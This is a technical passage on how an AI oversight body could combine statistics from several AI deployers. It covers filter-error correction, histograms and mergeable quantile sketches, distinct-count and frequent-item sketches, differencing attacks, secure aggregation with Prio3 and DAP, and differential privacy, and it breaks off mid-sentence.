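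Suppose that 10 of 10,000 sessions contain a real problem. The filter detects 90% of real problems and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, which would be respectable for an automatic classifier. It catches 9 of the 10 problem sessions and wrongly flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The company therefore reports about 109 flagged sessions, roughly eleven times the true number of problem sessions.

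If both error rates are known, there is a simple correction, which epidemiologists also use for screening tests. The share of sessions flagged is the detection rate times the real share, plus the false-alarm rate times the rest. Solving for the real share gives

real share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

In this example, that is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 10 sessions in 10,000.

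If all three deployers' filters had these error rates, false alarms alone would account for the 1% of sessions flagged at A and C, and the corrected estimate for both would be zero real cases. B's 5% would correspond to about 4.5 real cases in its 100 sessions. Correcting the total of 104 also gives about 4.5, so an aggregator can apply the formula after adding, as long as every deployer uses the same filter. If the filters differ, each deployer's figure has to be corrected before adding. B's filter might be stricter, and if its false-alarm rate were 5%, the estimate for B would also be zero. A regulator that telephoned B should therefore begin by asking about the filter.

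The formula is least reliable when real cases are rare, because the number of false alarms varies by chance from week to week. With 10 real cases every week, the corrected estimate would usually fall between about −12 and 32. Although a count can't be negative, an aggregator should not round negative estimates up to zero before adding them, because that would make the long-run total too high. Adding up a year of estimates reduces the error relative to the total, which would be 520 cases, give or take about 160.

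A wrong error rate makes the corrected count wrong, however much data the company collects. If the company reports 109 flags and the true false-alarm rate is 0.9% rather than 1%, the corrected count is 21 cases instead of 10. Reviewers would have to check about 38,000 harmless sessions to measure a false-alarm rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point. The rates can also change with a new model version, a new language or a new kind of attack, and a filter may do worse on real users than on its test set. If the detection rate is no higher than the false-alarm rate, the filter doesn't separate real cases from harmless ones and the formula is useless.

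With so few flagged sessions, it would be better for people at the company to read all 109. They would find the 9 real cases, and the company could report a confirmed count next to the raw one. Confirmed counts can be added across companies as easily as raw counts, but they would still omit the one case that the filter missed. Reviewers could look for that case in a random sample of unflagged sessions, but like the auditor who re-checked 300 sessions at C, they would probably not find it.

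## What can be done about medians and other statistics that need all the values?

An aggregator can't compute an exact median from one round of short reports, whatever numbers the reports contain. It can get close with a histogram, a random sample or a mergeable sketch (a compact approximate summary that can be combined with others without losing its error guarantee). It can also get the exact answer by asking several rounds of simple counting questions. A histogram with well-chosen buckets is probably enough for most of what an oversight body would want to know about AI activity.

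Medians are worth some effort because a few extreme values, real or false, can change an average a lot but barely change a median.

### Why three medians are not enough

Suppose that three sites each hold three values and report the median and the count.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Reported medians | Overall median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 | 2, 5, 8 | 5 |
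| Case 2 | 1, 2, 9 | 1, 5, 9 | 8, 8, 9 | 2, 5, 8 | 8 |

The aggregator receives the same reports in both cases, so any formula will give the same answer for both, and that answer will be wrong in at least one of them.

Longer reports don't solve the problem. Site 1 in the first case holds 1, 2 and 3. If the only other site holds two values below 1, the overall median is 1. If it holds one value below 1 and one above 3, the median is 2, and if both are above 3, the median is 3. Site 1 has to report without access to the other site's values, so its report has to let the aggregator recover all three of its own. The same argument applies to a site with a million different values. This is why Gray and colleagues class the median as holistic. Their other examples of holistic statistics are the most frequent value and the rank of a value (its position in the sorted list).

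Madden and colleagues measured how much data this takes by simulating their TAG system on a square grid of 2,500 sensors with no lost messages. They added up the bytes that all the sensors sent in one round.

| Statistic | Bytes per round, all sensors |
|---|---|
| Count or maximum | About 5,000 |
| Average | About 10,000 |
| Number of distinct values | 73,000 |
| Median | About 90,000 |
| Any statistic, with every reading sent to the root | About 90,000 |

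Computing the median inside the network saved nothing, because every sensor had to forward all the readings from the sensors below it. The distinct count saved little because few sensors had the same reading. Madden and colleagues also tried a histogram of readings between 0 and 1,000 in buckets ten units wide. They describe it as an efficient way to get the overall shape of the data. They report that it took about 9,000 messages but don't give a figure in bytes, so it can't go in the table.

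Battery power doesn't limit companies, and the 10,000 session lengths from deployers A, B and C would fit in a file smaller than a photograph. For a dataset of that size, an oversight body could ask for only the list of lengths. This gets harder with billions of sessions, and a list with one value for every session is closer to a raw log than many companies would like.

### Histograms

For a histogram, the companies first agree on the bucket edges. Each company counts the sessions in each bucket and sends the counts to the aggregator, which adds them up. The table shows made-up counts for the three deployers.

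| Session length in minutes | A | B | C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 130 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,130 |
| 2 to under 4 | 400 | 1 | 2,700 | 3,101 |
| 4 to under 6 | 320 | 3 | 2,750 | 3,073 |
| 6 to under 10 | 145 | 10 | 1,950 | 2,105 |
| 10 to under 20 | 5 | 42 | 480 | 527 |
| 20 to 60 | 0 | 44 | 20 | 64 |

With 10,000 sessions, the median length is midway between the 5,000th and 5,001st shortest. The first two buckets hold 4,231 sessions and the first three hold 7,304, so the median must be in the third bucket, between four and six minutes. If the sessions are spread evenly within that bucket, the median is about 4.5 minutes.

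The error is never more than the width of the bucket, and merging introduces no further error because the aggregator only adds counts. Each deployer sends one number per bucket, here six in total. Halving the width of every bucket doubles how many numbers each deployer sends.

This histogram is much less precise for the longest sessions. The 99.9th percentile is the length that 99.9% of sessions don't exceed, which here is the length of the 9,990th shortest session. That session falls in the last bucket, so its length could be anywhere from 20 minutes to 55 minutes, the length of the longest session. Using narrow buckets throughout would fix this, but most of the counts would then be for lengths that hardly ever occur.

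A better arrangement makes each bucket wider than the one before by a constant factor. This is the idea behind DDSketch, a sketch that engineers use to monitor response times. To keep the error in any reported value below a share α, the factor is

γ = (1 + α) / (1 − α),

and bucket i covers the values from γ^(i−1) to γ^i. For any value in that bucket, the program reports 2γ^i / (γ + 1), which is α too high for a value at the bottom edge and α too low for one at the top. With α at 1%, each bucket is about 2% wider than the last, and about 570 buckets cover every length from one second to a day. Two companies merge their sketches by adding the counts in matching buckets. Some versions cap the number of buckets and combine the lowest ones when they run out, in which case the error limit no longer holds for the smallest values.

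The counts can be combined only if the buckets have the same edges. If A's second bucket ends at four minutes and C's ends at five, nobody can add the two counts without guessing how many of C's sessions lasted between four and five minutes.

### Finding a median by counting

An aggregator can find the exact median if it can ask the sites more than one question. For different values of x, it asks each site how many of its values are at or below x and adds the answers. If the sites have nine values in total, the median is the fifth smallest, so the aggregator looks for the smallest x for which the answers add up to at least five.

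In Case 2, the three sites hold 1, 2, 9; 1, 5, 9; and 8, 8, 9. All the values are known to be whole numbers from 1 to 9, so the aggregator starts at 5, the middle of that range.

| Question | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Total | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many at or below 5? | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | The median is above 5 |
| How many at or below 7? | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | The median is above 7 |
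| How many at or below 8? | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | The median is 8 |

In Case 1, the total for the first question is 5, so the median is at most 5. The aggregator then asks about 3 and 4, gets totals of 3 and 4, and concludes that the median is 5. The first question distinguishes the two cases, which looked identical from the medians.

Each question halves the range of possible answers. Session lengths in whole seconds up to a day have 86,400 possible values, so 17 questions are always enough, however many sessions there are. With a different target, the same search finds any other percentile. *Mergeable Summaries* (Agarwal, Cormode and colleagues, 2013) uses it to look up percentiles in a single summary that can estimate ranks.

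The saving over sending everything can be modest. With readings from 0 to 1,000, as in the TAG simulation, ten counts at 5,000 bytes each would take 50,000 bytes, compared with 90,000 for the full median, and that excludes the data used to send the questions to the sensors. For companies, the extra rounds matter more than the bytes. Each company has to keep its records unchanged until the last question, and somebody has to run a service that answers promptly, because 17 rounds of weekly reports would take four months. An aggregator can shorten this by asking about 99 values at once. Each round then produces a histogram with 100 buckets, and the next round divides only the bucket that contains the median, so three rounds are enough to find the median to the second.

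Since every answer is just a count, any method for verifying counts can also verify a median.

### Random samples

A random sample is the most flexible substitute, because the receiver can use it to calculate anything the full records would allow, though less precisely. However, samples from companies of different sizes are difficult to merge. If B and C each sent 100 randomly chosen sessions and the aggregator mixed them, B's sessions would make up half the sample, although B ran only 1% of all the sessions.

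Agarwal and colleagues describe a standard remedy in which each company gives every session a random number between 0 and 1 and sends the k sessions with the smallest numbers. The aggregator combines the lists and again keeps the k smallest. The result is a random sample of all the sessions, because C has 89 times as many chances as B to draw a small number. If k is 1,000, B sends all 100 of its sessions, and the aggregator keeps about ten of them.

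The error in a sample's median depends on the number of sessions sampled and hardly at all on the total number of sessions. For a sample of k sessions, the standard error is about 50 / √k percentage points of rank. With 1,000 sampled sessions it is 1.6 points, so the sample's median will usually lie between the 47th and 53rd percentiles of the full data. Halving the error requires a sample four times as large.

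Samples are poor for estimating extreme percentiles. Ten of the 10,000 sessions lie above the 99.9th percentile. A sample of 1,000 contains one of them on average, and none about a third of the time. The sample also consists of real records, so a company reveals more about the sampled sessions than it would with a histogram.

### What makes a sketch mergeable

Quantile sketches are designed to estimate quantiles (the general word for medians and percentiles) more accurately than a random sample of the same size. Programmers had several good ones by the early 2000s, but many worked properly only when a single computer read all the data. When two computers each made a sketch and a third combined them, the error grew. Agarwal and colleagues note that an earlier method for merging one popular sketch, by Greenwald and Khanna, could double the error limit in a single merge. Designers could compensate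 by making the original sketches more accurate, but only if they knew in advance how many merges there would be.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore defined a stricter property. Let S(D, ε) be any valid summary of the data D with error limit ε, and let k(n, ε) be the largest size that such a summary can have for n values. The method is mergeable if some algorithm can take any two summaries S(D₁, ε) and S(D₂, ε) and produce a summary

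S(D₁ ⊎ D₂, ε),

where ⊎ means putting the two sets of data together and keeping duplicates. The new summary must have the same ε and be no larger than k(n₁ + n₂, ε). Sums and maximums satisfy this with no error at all. For methods that involve chance, the definition requires the error limit to hold with at least a fixed probability after any number of merges.

In an aggregation tree, this means that A and C can merge their sketches through an industry association, B's sketch can be added later through its model's developer, and the final error limit is the same as if one computer had read all 10,000 records. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on an irregular tree of 1,024 simulated sensors. Their mergeable sketches performed as well as or better than earlier methods that required the tree's size or height in advance.

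They also define a weaker property, one-way mergeability, which the Greenwald-Khanna sketch does have. It requires one of the two sketches in each merge to come straight from the data, not from an earlier merge. A single aggregator could therefore merge sketches from a hundred deployers, but two associations that had each merged their members' sketches could not then merge the results.

### One merge, step by step

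The simplest of Agarwal and colleagues' quantile methods requires only sorting and a coin flip. Suppose one company has four sessions lasting 2, 3, 5 and 12 minutes, and another has four lasting 1, 4, 6 and 30 minutes.

The aggregator sorts all eight lengths to get 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 12, 30. It then flips a coin. On heads it keeps the values in odd positions (1, 3, 5 and 12), and on tails it keeps the values in even positions (2, 4, 6 and 30). Each remaining value counts as two sessions.

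If someone asks how many sessions lasted five minutes or less, the true answer is 5. The summary contains three such values after heads, which gives an answer of 6, and two after tails, which gives 4. Each answer is off by one, but the method is right on average. For four minutes or less, both versions give the correct answer of 4.

The merged summary is no bigger than either of the originals, and an aggregator can merge it with another summary of eight sessions in the same way. Each value then counts as four sessions, and the merge can shift an answer by two. The errors double at each level of the tree, but there are also half as many merges, and because of the coin flips many of the errors cancel out. If 2^m equal summaries of k values each go through m levels of merging, level i has 2^(m−i) merges with an error of at most 2^(i−1) each. Adding up the squares of these errors gives a total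 variance below 2^(2m−1), so the standard error of any count is below 2^m / √2. As a share of all n = 2^m × k values, that is less than

1 / (k√2).

With 100 values per summary, the standard error is below 0.71% of the sessions, however many levels the tree has. A random sample would need about 5,000 sessions to be as accurate near the median.

Deployers differ in size, and the method handles this much as people carry digits in addition. With k at 100, each company keeps sets of 100 values. A set's weight is the number of sessions each of its values stands for, which can be 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. B's 100 sessions form one set with weight 1. A's 1,000 form two sets, with weights 8 and 2. C's 8,900 form four sets, with weights 64, 16, 8 and 1.

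The aggregator merges any two sets of equal weight, starting with the lightest. B's set and C's lightest set, both with weight 1, make a set with weight 2. This merges with A's set of weight 2 to make one with weight 4. The two sets with weight 8 make one with weight 16, which merges with C's set of weight 16 to make one with weight 32. Sets with weights 64, 32 and 4 remain, representing 6,400, 3,200 and 400 sessions. The aggregator now holds 300 values instead of 10,000, and the standard error of any count is at most about 50 sessions, or half a percent of the total.

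Later sketches use the same step but need less memory. KLL, named after its designers Karnin, Lang and Liberty, keeps a series of buffers. When one fills up, the program sorts it, discards every other value and moves the rest up to the next buffer. The sketch's size is proportional to 1/ε and doesn't depend on the number of sessions, which is the best possible for this kind of error limit.

### Extreme percentiles

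KLL and the method above have additive error limits, which means that a value's estimated rank among n values is within εn of its true rank. With ε at 1% and 10,000 sessions, the estimate can be off by up to 100 places. That is acceptable for the median, but an estimate of the 99.9th percentile could be anything from the 98.9th percentile to the maximum.

*Relative Error Streaming Quantiles* (Cormode, Karnin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with web response times, where the 98.5th percentile can be as low as 2 seconds and the 99.5th as high as 20. An error of one percentage point in rank could therefore give 2 seconds instead of 20. Measures of AI use could easily have tails like this. If most agents stop after a few minutes and a handful run unattended all night, an oversight body will care mostly about the ones that keep running.

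Cormode and colleagues' ReqSketch limits the error to εR instead of εn, where R is the value's rank counted from whichever end the user cares about. If ε is 1% and the user cares about long sessions, the sketch has to keep all of the 100 longest, because 1% of a rank below 100 is less than one place. It needs roughly every second one of the next 200, every fourth one of the next 400, and so on. An ideal sketch of this kind would keep about 660 of 10,000 values, or 2,300 of a billion, and ReqSketch needs more. When a buffer fills up, ReqSketch leaves at least the half nearest the important end alone and thins out only values from the other half. It is fully mergeable, and the open-source library Apache DataSketches includes a version.

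Proving that this sketch can be merged was difficult because each buffer uses a running count of its past thinnings to decide how many values to thin next, and it is not obvious what the count should be after two buffers merge. Domes and Veselý (2025), in *Relative Error Streaming Quantiles with Seamless Mergeability via Adaptive Compactors*, replaced the count with marks that are attached to the values and stay in place during a merge. This made the proof much simpler and kept the same limit on the sketch's size. They also proved a smaller limit for trees that always merge sketches of similar-sized datasets.

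*Almost Optimal Relative Error Streaming Quantiles with Full Mergeability* (Domes and Veselý, 2026) extends the smaller size, or close to it, to any tree. It proves a size limit that grows with log(εn) times some much smaller terms, whereas ReqSketch's grows with log(εn) to the power 1.5. Domes and Veselý also found a fixable flaw in the error analysis of a later version of the ReqSketch paper.

The new limit is an advance in theory, but it doesn't show that the sketch would be smaller in practice. For a billion values with ε at 1%, and ignoring the constants these formulas omit, the new expression is more than twice the old one. The early experiments, on up to a billion values, are a better reason for interest. The new sketch had about half the error of ReqSketch after merging sketches of similar-sized datasets, and similar error without merging. The code is a short demonstration program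 whose settings have not been tuned yet, so an oversight body that needed such a sketch today should choose ReqSketch.

The aggregator often wouldn't need a sketch to find an extreme percentile. The N largest values are algebraic, as the previous section explained, so lists of them combine exactly. Among 10,000 sessions, the 99.9th percentile is the eleventh longest. If each of three deployers sends its eleven longest session lengths, the aggregator can find the exact answer from those 33 numbers. The deployers have to know roughly how many sessions there are in total, so that their lists are long enough. With a billion sessions, each list would need about a million entries, and a sketch would be better.

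### Choosing a quantile sketch

| Sketch | Error limit | Fully mergeable? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| q-digest | Rank within εn | Yes | Needs the range of possible values in advance |
| KLL | Rank within εn, with high probability | Yes | Poor at extreme percentiles |
| ReqSketch | Rank within εR, with high probability | Yes | Bigger than KLL, and accurate at only one end |
| Domes and Veselý's 2026 sketch | Rank within εR, with high probability | Yes | Only demonstration code exists |
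| t-digest | None in the worst case | It supports merging, but has no limit to preserve | Some data make the error almost arbitrarily large |
| DDSketch | Value within a share α | Yes | Can't separate values that are very close together |

DDSketch limits the error in the reported value, while the others limit the error in rank. If the true 99.5th percentile is 20 seconds, DDSketch with α at 1% will report between 19.8 and 20.2 seconds, however steeply the times rise around that point. But if half of all sessions last between 300 and 302 seconds, they may all land in one bucket, and the sketch can't order them. An oversight body would rarely care about the order of sessions that differ by two seconds, so a limit on the value error is usually more useful.

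The q-digest divides the range of possible values into halves, quarters and so on, and keeps counts for the pieces that contain enough data. It uses no randomness, so two people who merge the same sketches with the same program should get the same result, which makes the merge easy to check. It needs a known range, which is fine for session lengths or percentages but would be a problem for text.

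Many engineers use t-digest, which Domes and Veselý describe as usually very accurate in practice. That may be good enough for a company monitoring its own servers. But a company reporting to a regulator may prefer a particular answer, and researchers have constructed data that make t-digest fail badly. I would not accept it for these reports when KLL and DDSketch are available.

### Counting distinct users

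A person who uses both A's and C's systems appears in both companies' user counts, so the sum counts that person twice. As with sessions, an exact total would require the companies to share lists of IDs.

HyperLogLog, a standard sketch for counting different IDs, uses a hash function to turn each ID into a string of zeros and ones that looks random but is always the same for the same ID. About one string in 1,024 begins with ten zeros, so if the longest run of zeros at the start of any string is ten, there were probably on the order of a thousand different IDs. A user who comes back a hundred times produces the same string each time, so repeat visits don't change the estimate.

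One run of zeros gives only a crude estimate, since a single lucky string can throw it off. HyperLogLog therefore uses the first few bits of each string to assign it to one of m registers, and each register stores the longest run it has received. A formula combines the registers into one estimate, with a relative standard error of about

1.04 / √m.

With 1,024 registers the error is 3.25%, and with 16,384 it is 0.81%. The larger version takes up about 12 kilobytes, whether there are a million users or a billion. To merge two sketches, the aggregator keeps the larger of the two numbers for each register. Agarwal and colleagues describe this kind of summary as easy to merge, because the larger of two groups' maximums is the maximum of the combined group.

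The companies must use the same hash function on the same kind of ID. If A identifies people by email address and C by account number, every user they share will count twice, and no one will be able to tell from the sketches.

The method is also bad at measuring small overlaps. Suppose two deployers have 400,000 and 700,000 users, and 10,000 people use both. The merged sketch should give 1,090,000, and subtracting that from the sum of the two separate figures should give the overlap. But even with 16,384 registers, the standard error of the merged figure is almost 9,000, nearly as large as the overlap.

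### Finding the most frequent items

An oversight body might ask which tools AI agents call most often. Lists of each company's most-used tools can miss the answer. For example, one company's agents might call a calendar 40 times and a search engine 39 times, while another's call a code editor 40 times and the same search engine 39 times. The search engine is the most used overall, with 78 calls, but it tops neither company's list.

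When the possible items form a short, fixed list, the companies can count each one and the aggregator can add the counts exactly. Sketches are useful when there are too many possible items to list, such as all the web addresses that agents open. One such sketch, the Misra-Gries summary, uses k counters. If an item already has a counter, the program adds one to it. If it doesn't and a counter is free, the program assigns that counter to the item and sets it to one. If other items are using all k counters, the program subtracts one from each, frees any that reach zero, and discards the new item.

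Suppose there are two counters and B's agents call search, search, files, search, mail, files, search. After the first four calls, the counters show search 3 and files 1. No counter is free for the call to mail, so search falls to 2 and files is removed. After the last two calls, the summary is search 3, files 1. The true numbers are 4 and 2, so both counts in the summary are one too low.

Each subtraction cancels k + 1 different calls, one for each counter plus the new item. If there were n calls and the counters now add up to n̂, no item can be too low by more than

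(n − n̂) / (k + 1).

For B, this is (7 − 4) / 3 = 1. No counter is ever too high.

Suppose that A's agents made nine calls, five to a code editor, three to search and one to a calendar, and that A's summary is code 4, search 2. To merge it with the other summary (search 3, files 1), the aggregator adds matching counters and gets search 5, code 4, files 1. A summary can hold only two counters, so the aggregator subtracts the third-largest number, 1, from all three and keeps search 4 and code 3. The error limit is now (16 − 7) / 3 = 3, and both counters are within 3 of the true totals, which are 7 for search and 5 for code. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the limit holds after any number of such merges.

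With 99 counters, Misra-Gries undercounts each item by at most 1% of all calls and includes every item that makes up more than 1% of them. SpaceSaving, a related method, gives upper limits on the counts instead of lower ones, and Agarwal and colleagues show that a program can convert either summary into the other. Neither method helps with rare events. A tool that agents use once in 100,000 calls would probably be missing from the summary, even if it is the one a regulator fears most, so the regulator has to name it in advance and ask for a separate count.

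### Matching the method to the question

| Oversight question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| How long does a typical agent session last? | A histogram with agreed edges |
| What is the exact median, for example for a legal threshold? | Repeated counting questions |
| How long do the longest 0.1% of sessions last? | Lists of the longest sessions for small datasets, and DDSketch or ReqSketch for very large ones |
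| What share of sessions ran for more than eight hours? | A plain count, with no sketch |
| How many different people used these systems? | HyperLogLog |
| Which web addresses do agents open most often? | Misra-Gries |
| What might we want to ask next year? | A random sample, kept by the companies |

An oversight body that asks for the 99.9th percentile often wants to know how many sessions exceeded some limit of concern. If it can name the limit, each company can send an exact count, and the aggregator can add the counts without any of the methods in this section. Percentiles are more useful when nobody yet knows where the limit should be.

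Fixed histograms are easier to use than most sketches because a company can produce one with a spreadsheet and a regulator can read it without special software. Sketches require everyone to use compatible programs with the same settings, including the error limit and, for HyperLogLog, the hash function. Sketches are already widely used in database and monitoring software, but no AI reporting rule seems to specify one. A regulator could start with a histogram whose buckets grow by a constant factor, which needs only a published list of edges, and add a list of the longest sessions if the last bucket turned out to matter.

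## Do totals protect the people and companies behind them?

Totals protect people and companies less than they seem to, because anyone who knows part of a total, or has another to compare it with, can often work out the rest. Secure aggregation stops intermediaries from seeing the individual figures, and differential privacy limits what the published result reveals about any one person. Neither gives a company much protection when only a few companies report.

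### Subtracting one total from another

Suppose the industry association reports 104 flagged sessions out of 10,000 for deployers A, B and C. Someone then asks for the same week's figures for members with more than 500 sessions, and the association answers 99 out of 9,900. Both totals cover thousands of sessions, but subtracting the second from the first leaves 5 flagged sessions out of 100, which is exactly what B reported.

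This is a differencing attack, and it works on people too. B reports five flagged sessions for a week in October. After an employee leaves, B runs the report again for the same week, counting only current staff, and gets four. Anyone with both reports knows that the former employee had a flagged session. Encrypting the data wouldn't help, because the correct totals are enough to reveal this.

Companies that contribute to a total already know part of it. Company A can subtract its own 10 flags and learn that B and C had 94 between them. If A and C share their counts, they can work out B's. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* treats a group of colluding analysts as a single analyst, which is the right assumption here because limiting what each recipient gets does little if recipients can talk to each other.

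### Minimum group sizes

The usual defence is to publish nothing about groups below a certain size, such as 20 people or three companies. This prevents disclosures such as a "total" for one user, but readers can still subtract one total from another. Groups of 10,000 and 9,900 sessions would both pass any reasonable minimum, yet if the larger contains the smaller, subtracting their totals reveals the total for the other 100 sessions. Similarly, if the association hides only B's row because it is small, readers can calculate it by subtracting A's and C's rows from the published total, so the association has to hide a second row as well.

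How well a minimum protects people and companies also depends on what it counts. B's 100 sessions might come from only four employees, and a minimum of 50 sessions would still allow that total to be reported. A minimum of three companies does little to protect C, which accounts for 89 of the 104 flags. A can subtract its own 10 flags from the total and work out that C had at most 94. Statistical offices have the same problem with industries that one firm dominates, and they often withhold totals for those industries even when enough firms have reported.

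An aggregator could compare each new request with all earlier ones and refuse any that would allow a subtraction. But this would only work if it also had every total that anyone else had published about the same sessions.

### Adding numbers that nobody can read

Secure aggregation deals with a different risk, that the aggregator itself sees each company's figure. The simplest version uses secret sharing between two servers. All the arithmetic is modulo 1,000, meaning only the last three digits are kept.

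| Deployer | Flagged sessions | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 713 | 297 |
| B | 5 | 402 | 603 |
| C | 89 | 250 | 839 |
| Sum, modulo 1,000 | 104 | 365 | 739 |

B picks 402 at random, then chooses 603 so that the two shares add to 1,005, which leaves 5 after dropping the first digit. Each server adds the shares it receives and passes on only the sum. The oversight body adds the two sums, 365 and 739, to get 1,104, then drops the first digit to get the correct total of 104.

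The share 402 gives Server 1 no information about B's count, because B was equally likely to pick 402 whatever its count was. Every count from 0 to 999 remains possible, and each would pair 402 with exactly one second share. The modulus has to be larger than any possible total, because with a modulus of 1,000, a true total of 1,104 would also come out as 104. Real systems use a much larger modulus.

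The method works for any statistic that can be computed from sums. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) lists sums, averages, standard deviations, histograms and estimates of the median among the possibilities. The sums used to compute an average or a variance therefore need no changes, nor does a histogram with agreed bucket edges. A maximum is not a sum, so the companies would have to find it less directly, for example from the highest non-empty histogram bucket.

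With plain secret sharing, the servers can't detect a false number, because shares of any number look equally random. If B sent shares of 950 instead of 5, the total would come out as 49, since adding 950 modulo 1,000 is the same as subtracting 50.

### Prio3 and the Distributed Aggregation Protocol

Prio3, which Barnes and colleagues specify, adds a proof that each input is within the allowed range. Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, set out the messages that the parties exchange to run a scheme like Prio3. Their protocol, DAP, is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. With Prio3, DAP works like this:

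1. The client, which holds the measurement, encodes it as a list of numbers. A safety flag needs only a single 0 or 1. The client splits the list into two shares, creates a proof that the measurement is valid, and splits the proof too.
2. It encrypts one set of shares for each server and uploads both sets to the server that coordinates the work, the Leader. The Leader passes the second set to the other server, the Helper, but can't read or change it.
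3. The two servers each run a calculation on their own shares and exchange the results. Together, the results show whether the measurement is valid and nothing else about it. The servers reject invalid reports.
4. Each server adds the valid shares to its running total for the batch, such as all the reports for one week.
5. The collector, here the oversight body, asks for the batch. The servers refuse if it contains fewer reports than the agreed minimum, or if the collector has already had it. Otherwise each server encrypts its total for the collector, which adds the two together.

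A flag x is valid if x × (x − 1) = 0. Prio3 uses a prime modulus, so only 0 and 1 satisfy this equation. Modulo 1,000, the numbers 376 and 625 would also pass. The servers can't check the equation by themselves, because each can add its shares but can't multiply the hidden numbers. The client therefore does the multiplication and supplies a proof that the servers can test at random points, using only additions and multiplications by known numbers. A false proof has a small chance of passing, which designers can reduce by using larger numbers or several proofs. For a count of up to 1,000, the client writes the number as ten binary digits and proves that each is 0 or 1. For a histogram, it proves that one entry is 1 and the rest are 0.

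An input can pass the validity check and still be false. Geoghegan and colleagues give the example of a user who spends 30 seconds on a task but reports 60, which passes if the limit is 60 seconds. B could likewise falsely report no flags, and its proof would still be valid.

Geoghegan and colleagues designed DAP for a large number of clients and warn that reasonable privacy depends on having them. If the only clients are companies A, B and C, a batch contains three reports, and two of the companies can together work out the third's figure. Deployers could instead send one report per session, containing a 0 or a 1. They would have to report unflagged sessions too, because if B sent a report only when its filter raised a flag, the Leader could find B's total by counting B's reports.

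With one report per session, a dishonest Leader might assemble a batch from B's sessions alone. A minimum batch size of 50 would not prevent this, since B has 100 sessions. An attacker could also fill a batch with invented reports and subtract them from the total afterwards, leaving only the genuine reports' contribution. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest that the servers authenticate clients and check that each batch includes enough different ones. This is hard for an app that anyone can use without logging in, but it should be easy for a regulator that knows which companies have to report.

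DAP also blocks one kind of subtraction by letting the collector get the total for each batch only once. The servers then reject late reports for that batch, because subtracting the first total from a second would reveal what the late reports contained. If B's figures arrived two days after collection, they would be lost. An oversight body would have to choose between waiting for the slowest company and publishing an incomplete total. Searching for a median by repeated counting would also be awkward, since the companies would have to upload new reports for each count.

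### Who has to be honest

DAP keeps individual measurements private as long as at least one of the two servers follows the rules. If both servers pool their shares, they can read every measurement. The total, however, is correct only if both servers follow the rules. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that a server can change the result without detection by altering its own share of the total. If server 2 reported 649 instead of 739, the oversight body would calculate 14 flags instead of 104, and every validity proof would still pass.

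The choice of operators therefore matters more than the cryptography. If an oversight body ran one server and the industry association ran the other, they would have little reason to collude, so the companies' figures should be safe. But the association might want a lower total, and it could produce one without the oversight body's help. An independent body with no stake in the result would be a better partner, although someone would have to pay for it.

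The privacy guarantee also has a gap when the server operators contribute data. Stanislav Smyshlyaev, who guided the Prio3 draft through review, described a case with two servers whose operators are also the only clients. Whoever learns the sum can subtract their own figure and get the other's, even though one party was honest throughout. His comments, in the document history in IRTF's *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (2026), proposed dropping the claim that one honest party is enough or excluding this arrangement. (The Internet Research Task Force, IRTF, is the IETF's research counterpart.)

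Neither document is final. DAP is at draft 20, dated 21 October 2026. Its working group has reached consensus, but the IETF still lists unresolved issues and a need for another revision. Prio3 is in draft 22 of Barnes and colleagues' document, dated 14 August, and the IRTF's steering group began its final poll on 18 October. Programmers can already use two public implementations listed by the IRTF, one of them from the internet company Cloudflare.

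### What differential privacy guarantees

Secure aggregation gives the oversight body an exact total, which leaves it open to subtraction. Differential privacy addresses this by adding random noise. Let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ only in one person's records, and let M be the program that produces the published figure. The program is ε-differentially private if, for any set of possible results O,

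P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ O).

With ε at 1, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.72. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the employee with the Tuesday session got a flag. The published figure can move that estimate no higher than 73% and no lower than 27%, even if the observer already knows about every other session.

For a count, the standard method is to add Laplace noise, which is zero on average and becomes less likely by a factor of e^ε with each step away from zero. Adding or removing one flagged session moves the count by one step, so no result becomes more than e^ε times as likely. The standard deviation of the noise is

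√2 / ε,

or about 1.4 when ε is 1. Instead of 104, the oversight body would usually get a number between 101 and 107, and the flag rate would be between 1.01% and 1.07%. That is a very small price for the protection.

The noise is the same size for a small group, so it distorts the total more. B's five flags would usually be reported as a number between two and eight. Even two is more than the one flag B would be expected to get in 100 sessions at a rate of 1%.

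This calculation covers only one session, but a person may have many. If one employee could account for up to ten flagged sessions in a week, hiding that employee requires ten times as much noise, with a standard deviation of 14. A deployer can reduce the noise needed by counting each user at most once, but the total then measures flagged users rather than flagged sessions.

NIST, the US standards institute, describes differential privacy as relatively mature and says that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have used it successfully. It also warns that vendors' promises are hard to compare because standards are lacking. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. A claim of differential privacy means little without the value of epsilon, which limits how much one person's data can affect the results.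 With epsilon at 10, one person's data could change the probability of a result by a factor of about 22,000. A regulator should ask what epsilon is, whether the guarantee protects a session or a person, and what period it covers.

### Who adds the noise

*A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) distinguishes central, local and distributed trust models. In the central model, one trusted party sees the exact data and adds noise once. In the local model, every source adds noise before sending anything, so nobody has to trust the aggregator, but the results are far less accurate than in the central model.

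The classic local method is randomised response. With ε at 1, each session reports its true flag with a probability of 73.1% and the opposite with a probability of 26.9%. From the 10,000 sessions, the aggregator would receive about 2,737 reports of a flag, and only 76 of those would come from sessions that really had one. The formula that corrects for a filter's mistakes also works here, with 73.1% as the detection rate and 26.9% as the false-alarm rate. The corrected answer is 104 on average, but its standard deviation is

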